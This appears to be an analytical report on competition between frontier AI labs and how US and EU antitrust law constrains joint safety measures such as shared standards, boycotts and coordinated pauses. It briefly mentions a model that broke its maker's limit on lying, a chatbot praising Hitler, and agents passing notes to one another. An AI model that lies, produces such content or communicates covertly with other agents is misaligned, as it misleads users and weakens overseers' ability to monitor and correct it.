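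Peer influence can work in this model. If one firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But in the simple example, if one of the two firms commits to a 20% share, the other's best response is to drop only from 50% to about 43%. The chance of a catastrophe falls from 50% to 32%, but the careful firm's expected payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.22 while its rival's rises to 0.47.

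*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. In the model, when one lab slows to the pace that would suit the group, its rivals slow only part of the way. With three labs racing, AI goes from automating software engineering for machine learning to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, lowers the chance only to 53.6%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which sets up audits but no speed limit, would not slow the race.

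These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and chose the strength of competition so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research. The model also leaves customers out of the labs' payoffs, so it omits one of the main ways peer pressure is supposed to work, which is that careless labs lose business.

Economists also disagree about the effect of adding firms. In an earlier model by one of the three co-authors, Polborn (2025), more players make everyone less reckless, and the main danger comes from having at least two competitors. In that model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk can persist. Whether more labs mean more danger therefore depends on how the race works, but both models suggest that competitors will take risks they would all prefer to avoid.

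### Labs beyond the reach of peer pressure

If the most reckless competitor sets the pace, it matters whether other labs can influence that competitor. Peer pressure works through staff who might leave and customers who might ask questions, and some developers have little to fear from either.

Chinese labs are the usual example of rivals that pull safety standards down. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so customers there can't leave a careless Chinese lab for one of them. Axios reported in July 2026 that American labs and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead in AI. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F, which is consistent with the view that its safety practices lag behind.

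But Chinese developers have also made commitments. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. In December of that year, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Williams and colleagues list Shanghai AI Lab among 13 organisations that have published a safety framework.

The Chinese government also has more power over Chinese labs than any competitor does. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules largely target political and other unlawful content, so they are weak evidence of precautions against catastrophe, but they do show that Beijing can impose requirements on its AI companies.

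Chinese experts follow the American debate too. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published an account of Anthropic's proposal for a pause, including its argument that one lab pausing alone would achieve little. Together, this evidence suggests that Chinese labs could accept a common standard if their government backed it, but it doesn't show that a Chinese lab has ever changed a practice because an American one criticised it or set an example.

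Developers in China and elsewhere who release their models' weights pose a different problem, because they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Later criticism may affect the developer's next release but not the copies already in circulation. Marginal-risk clauses make this worse, because such a model becomes a permanent baseline for comparison. Microsoft compares its models with open-weight ones, and Google DeepMind may relax its security if public models of similar ability have less. An open-weight developer can therefore lower the standards these companies set for themselves, even if it has never felt pressure from them.

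In theory, openness could also ease the race. Gan finds that if every lab published its capabilities research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. But real releases come late, leave out much of the research and also help foreign competitors.

Some American companies are also hard to influence through peer pressure. xAI supplied few if any signatures to "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day, got an F in July 2026 and kept selling a model that broke the company's own limit on lying. When Grok praised Hitler, customers reacted and xAI apologised within days. The company can evidently respond to pressure over faults that its users see, but pressure has had much less effect on dangers that users don't see.

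How much these outsiders matter depends on how far behind they are. If a group of careful labs leads everyone else by six months, they can all delay for two months and still be four months ahead. If they lead by only one month, the same delay puts them a month behind. A careless competitor is therefore a good reason not to stop for a year, but a much weaker reason to refuse a delay of a few weeks.

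## How much coordinated pressure does antitrust law allow?

Even if every leading lab wanted to delay its next model by two months, US antitrust law might forbid them to agree to do so. The law protects competition by restricting what rivals may do together. Each lab may criticise or copy the others, but the law gets stricter as they coordinate more closely. The steps most likely to make labs follow a costly norm therefore carry the most legal risk.

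### What Section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". If OpenAI and Google each decide independently to delay a model, neither breaks Section 1, even if each expected the other to wait. If they promise each other to wait, they have an agreement, even if nobody writes it down. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that customers suing under Section 1 must allege facts that suggest an agreement, because similar behavior alone isn't enough.

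Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves that competitors made one of these agreements, the court usually won't consider their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that they could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

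A court would condemn an agreement among five labs to charge at least $30 a month for a chatbot, whatever their reasons. If the labs instead agreed to report their hacking tests in the same format, a court would weigh the agreement's effects, and the labs could argue that it makes models easier for customers to compare.

Customers who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses, and they can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies that took part. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government decides not to.

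### From a lone complaint to a joint pause

The table gives a rough ranking of the ways labs can put pressure on one another, from safest to riskiest.

| Action | Is there an agreement? | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One lab criticises a rival | No | Very low |
| One lab copies a rival's practice | No, if it decides for itself | Very low |
| Labs share safety information | Usually | Low for test methods and incidents, high for future prices or launch plans |
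| Labs set a joint safety standard | Yes | Moderate, depending on who writes it and whether labs may depart from it |
| Labs together refuse to deal with a lab that breaks the standard | Yes | High |
| Labs agree to slow down | Yes | Highest |

Boaz Barak and Samuel Marks ran little antitrust risk when they criticised xAI over Grok 4's missing system card. They worked for different companies, but as far as anyone knows, each spoke for himself. Peer pressure tends to need more than one critic, and antitrust law allows several labs to make the same complaint in the same week, as long as each decides to do so on its own. A lab that makes false claims about a rival could be sued for defamation or false advertising, but that is separate from antitrust.

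Copying a rival's safety practice is similarly safe under antitrust law. If OpenAI promised embedded evaluators because it admired Anthropic's promise, or because it feared losing recruits, it would still be making its own decision.

Sharing information privately carries more risk, because companies can use what they learn to stop competing. If a lab told its rivals that its agents had been passing notes to one another, few lawyers would see a threat to competition. But if it also told them when its next model would launch and at what price, they could plan to compete less aggressively. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to public ones, though commercial secrecy explains that choice at least as well.

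Labs can also lobby together. Under a doctrine from a 1961 Supreme Court case, competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. If all the leading labs asked Congress to require a 60-day wait before using new models in AI research, the doctrine would protect the request from antitrust liability, but not an agreement among them to start waiting before Congress acted.

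### Who writes the safety standard?

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court considered how companies can abuse a safety standard. A private association published a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. The code allowed builders to run wires through steel pipes, and a maker of plastic pipes asked the association to allow plastic too. The steel companies replied that plastic pipes might give off toxic fumes in a fire. They then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where group leaders directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost 394 to 390.

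The steel companies argued that they were only trying to influence the law, since governments would adopt the code. The Court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose members had their own money at stake. But it also said that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and are set through procedures that keep interested companies from biasing the result.

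A standard for system cards would probably pass antitrust review if independent experts helped to write it, any lab could comment and each lab remained free to publish something else. A ban on releasing model weights would be much harder to defend if it came from labs that sell access to closed models. It might make AI safer, but it would also remove those labs' cheapest competitors, as the steel companies had tried to do with theirs.

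### Punishing a lab together

A single company can generally choose whom it deals with. Anthropic could decide on its own to stop working with a lab that didn't publish system cards. If it got OpenAI and Google to promise to do the same, the three would be organising a boycott.

*Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) is the case most like an attempt by labs to enforce a norm. The guild's members designed expensive dresses, which other manufacturers copied and sold for less. The law did not protect the designs, so the members agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, many because they feared losing their supply. The guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, ran tribunals to decide disputes and fined members who sold to a blacklisted shop.

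The guild's system was excellent as peer enforcement, with a clear rule, a way to detect breaches, a painful penalty and people whose job was to impose it. The Supreme Court held that the system was illegal and objected to these same features. It called the guild "in reality an extra-governmental agency" that made rules and punished people for breaking them. It added that the boycott would have been unlawful even if every state had prohibited copying, because enforcing such a law was not the guild's job.

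The Court applied similar reasoning to a safety test in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). The American Gas Association refused to approve a manufacturer's burner, and gas utilities then refused to supply gas to people who used it. The manufacturer said the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Court let the lawsuit go ahead. The association could test burners and publish its opinion, but the utilities' refusal made the manufacturer's burner impossible to sell.

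The labs could be in much the same position. Suppose the companies in the earlier hypothetical agree not to rent computing power to Lab E until it publishes a system card. Lab E would probably give in within days, since it can't run its models without computing power. That would make the boycott a far stronger sanction than criticism and much harder to defend in court.

Expelling a lab from an industry body is less certain to break the law. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a cooperative of office-supply shops expelled a member, and the Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal. The plaintiff first had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something shops needed to compete. So the Frontier Model Forum could probably expel a company for breaking a reasonable safety rule, as long as the company could still build and sell models as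 a non-member. But the threat of expulsion would then put little pressure on the company to follow the rule.

### Is safety a defence?

Labs accused of restraining trade would probably argue that they were trying to prevent a disaster. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association made a similar argument and lost.

The society's ethics code prohibited engineers from competing on price for a job. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", though it did not deny that bad engineering can kill people. Congress had decided that competition was good for the country, so an industry couldn't exempt itself by arguing that competition was dangerous in its own case.

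Labs can still cite safety in court, but they have to explain how their agreement improves competition. For example, they could argue that buyers can't judge how safe a model is, so a common test helps them choose and rewards careful labs. That argument may well succeed. The argument for a joint pause is that competition pushes labs to release models before they are safe. This may be true, but it is very close to the argument the engineers lost with.

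*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. A company's lawyers would still have to decide whether to risk years of litigation to test that argument.

### Agreeing to slow down

A joint pause is an agreement among competitors not to develop or release products for a time. On its face, this limits output, so a court might hold it illegal per se, without considering the labs' reasons. In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down if its closest competitors verifiably did the same. That arrangement would face this legal risk as soon as they accepted.

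Whether antitrust law allows coordination depends on the details, as Felstead shows with a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. In their scheme, evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger and resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

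In the mildest version, each lab decides for itself whether to stop, and the public puts pressure on those that don't. This carries little legal risk because the labs have made no promises to one another. In the strictest version, the labs sign an agreement to stop, and a court could treat it as a plain limit on output. In a middle version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and decides when the labs must pause. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend. But one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, so a court might treat the separate contracts as a single agreement among the labs.

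A pause works best if labs commit to it, notify one another, let someone check compliance, and punish any lab that cheats. Felstead points out that a plaintiff would use these same facts to prove an illegal agreement. A vague understanding is legally safer, but it gives each lab more reason to doubt that the others are keeping to it.

The legal risk can be large even when the harm to each customer is small. Suppose 30 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a two-month joint delay made their subscriptions worth 10% less. Together they would have lost $120 million, and trebling raises the award to $360 million. If a lab sees a 10% chance of paying the full award, joining the delay has an expected legal cost of $36 million. That is more than the $20 million that a lab with a large stake in a norm gained by helping to preserve it in the earlier example, so the legal risk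 alone would deter that lab.

### When does "we will if they will" become an agreement?

In the repeated game described earlier, each lab keeps to a norm as long as the others do. Companies can legally come to behave this way by watching one another and drawing their own conclusions, but the antitrust risk grows when one of them announces the terms.

Companies may need to say very little to break antitrust law. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients and asking them to make other cinemas charge a minimum price. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court didn't require proof that they had talked to one another. It said it was enough that they took part "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited".

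A company can also face antitrust action for inviting a rival to collude, even if the rival doesn't accept. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a conference call that the company would end a price war if its rival met certain conditions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an invitation to collude. Section 1 didn't apply because there was no agreement, but the FTC used its separate power over unfair methods of competition, and Valassis settled the case in 2006.

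A conditional statement about safety therefore becomes riskier as it gets more specific and more clearly addressed to competitors. Anthropic's statement in June gave no date or terms, and it appeared in an essay that also asked policymakers to act. "We will hold our next model until 1 March if OpenAI and Google do the same" would be much closer to what Valassis did. The legally safest course is for a lab to announce its own delay without conditions, as Anthropic did in November. But this also gives rivals less reason to join, because they benefit whether or not they delay too.

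### The lawsuit over pacing

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first pacing essay. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products, and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide.

The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the favourable replies from the heads of rival labs as acceptance. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI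 did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (also reported in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object that the companies chose "collective restraint" over individual accountability. They don't object if a lab slows down by itself or asks Congress for a law, and they don't accuse the labs of inventing the danger.

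The plaintiffs' account of what the labs agreed to is weak. Musk promised nothing, and Altman promised only embedded evaluators, which don't limit output and which a lab might want regardless of what its rivals did. By early December the labs were still arguing in public about whether to have a common limit. But the plaintiffs could try to find out what the companies said to one another during those weeks of talks, and a private exchange about training schedules would help them far more than any essay. No ruling is known as of early December 2026.

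The lawsuit could discourage matching even if the plaintiffs lose. If OpenAI had announced its own six-week delay a few days after Anthropic did, it could have decided to do so independently, but its lawyers would have known that someone might call the announcement an acceptance.

### Sharing information about model copying

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working together against adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its model on answers from a competitor's model without permission. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that they were sharing information about such attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded with Microsoft in 2023.

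To spot a campaign spread across several labs, the labs might compare account details, the networks that requests come from and patterns of use, without revealing prices or launch dates. If one lab saw 500 unusual accounts, it might think little of them, but three labs sharing this information could recognise a single operation.

Chris Meserole, who runs the forum, testified that its member labs had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. He also said that such copying had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six. His testimony appears in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

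This is some of the better evidence that antitrust law discourages useful cooperation, because the labs had a strong commercial reason to stop the copying and still held back. But it is weak evidence of whether they would police one another, because they were defending their products against outsiders, which doesn't require accusing a fellow member of the forum. Neither xAI nor start-ups belong to the forum, so a safety rule among its members would leave out some of the labs that most need one.

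### The missing guidelines

American companies used to have official guidelines on working with competitors. The FTC and the Justice Department issued them in 2000 to explain how they judged collaborations between competitors, and described "safety zones" for those they were unlikely to challenge. One zone covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could compete with it. The zones did not cover agreements that were illegal per se, so they would have done little to protect a joint pause, but they could have reassured two labs that wanted to work on a safety test together.

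The DOJ and FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They said the guidelines no longer gave reliable guidance for modern markets, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. On 23 February 2026, when the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines, he said in an FTC statement that the previous administration had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment".

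The agencies took comments until 24 April. The think tank RAND and several others asked them to cover cooperation on AI risks. In July the agencies were still working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement is known as of early December.

Officials have given mixed signals. In April, a few days after the news about distillation, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, declined to comment on it specifically. He said he was open to "creative solutions" but had to keep "cracking down on unlawful collaborations", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). A lawyer at an AI lab could not safely approve anything based on those remarks.

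### Proposals for reform

People who want to make safety cooperation easier disagree about how much protection the labs need.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review letter | Tell labs whether an agency expects to challenge one specific plan | Often takes months |
| New guidelines | Explain how federal agencies would judge safety cooperation | Customers and states could still sue |
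| Wider research-venture law | Guarantee the rule of reason and end triple damages | Labs could still lose in court |
| Exemption for listed AI risks | Protect information sharing and some joint delays | Labs might use it as cover for collusion |
| Law requiring a pause | Make an agreement between labs unnecessary | Congress would have to pass it |

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which includes answers from a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another said that if courts let safety excuse a loss of competition, companies would soon ask them to weigh other social goals too. The Chamber did not name the experts or give a count, so the answers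 are better evidence of what specialists argue about than of how many hold each view.

Congress already has a model for limiting damages in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to customers' actual losses. In the example of the two-month delay, that limit would reduce a lab's expected legal cost from $36 million to $12 million, which is less than the $20 million it stood to gain. But the act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary restrictions that labs can link to a specific danger.

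Two senators and two representatives, from both parties, proposed a wider exemption on 23 July 2026. Their Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act lists six kinds of risk, including biological weapons and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. It would protect labs that share information, help one another or coordinate delays to address those risks. The labs would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only for that purpose, and notify the Justice Department before a joint delay. The department could still ask a court to stop them.

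An article in Just Security supports the bill by comparing it with cybersecurity. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about hackers. Companies remained uncertain, and 20 months later Congress passed a law that protected them. The comparison supports an exemption for warnings about dangerous models, which resemble warnings about hackers. It gives weaker support for exempting joint delays, since sharing information about hackers doesn't keep a product from customers. Advisers to the bill's sponsors wrote the article, so it is not a neutral source.

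As described, the bill would protect labs that choose to wait together but does not address punishing a lab that refuses. Boycotting a careless lab would presumably remain as legally risky as before.

A law that required every lab to pause at a certain threshold would avoid most of these problems, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A request from officials gives much weaker protection. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price fixing on the grounds that officials had known about it and approved it. Signing the White House Accord therefore doesn't by itself entitle the labs to agree on a slowdown.

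### European law

American labs also sell in Europe, where a US exemption would not protect them. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines how EU competition law might treat cooperation between AI developers. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans both agreements that restrict competition and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. A public exchange of conditional promises could therefore put labs at legal risk in Europe too.

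Article 101 has an exception that the Sherman Act lacks. Companies can defend an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress if customers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. A shared safety test could plausibly meet all four conditions, but if every leading lab agreed to a pause, they would have trouble showing that enough competition remained.

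The EU's top antitrust official doesn't seem eager to allow a slowdown. Law360's headline on the official's remarks was *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. At the same event, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them.

### Is the legal fear convenient?

Some critics think the labs exaggerate the antitrust problem. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

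Others suspect that the companies want protection from competition. In September, Ferguson said, giving his personal opinion, that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Regulations could keep new competitors out, and an exemption could let the existing companies stop competing with each other, as Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The Trump administration has since called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, although Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

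Labs have reason to fear antitrust law, since customers sued within a week of Amodei's essay. But a company can also use a real legal risk as an excuse not to coordinate. Labs that wanted to test how much the law allows could ask the Justice Department to review a narrow plan, such as a shared procedure for reporting incidents. If the department objected, the labs would have a much better case for an exemption than they have now.

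Antitrust law also can't explain most of what labs fail to do for safety. It doesn't stop a lab from publishing a better system card, giving outside evaluators access or telling the public that a rival's tests are poor, and it doesn't require a lab to keep training while a competitor waits.
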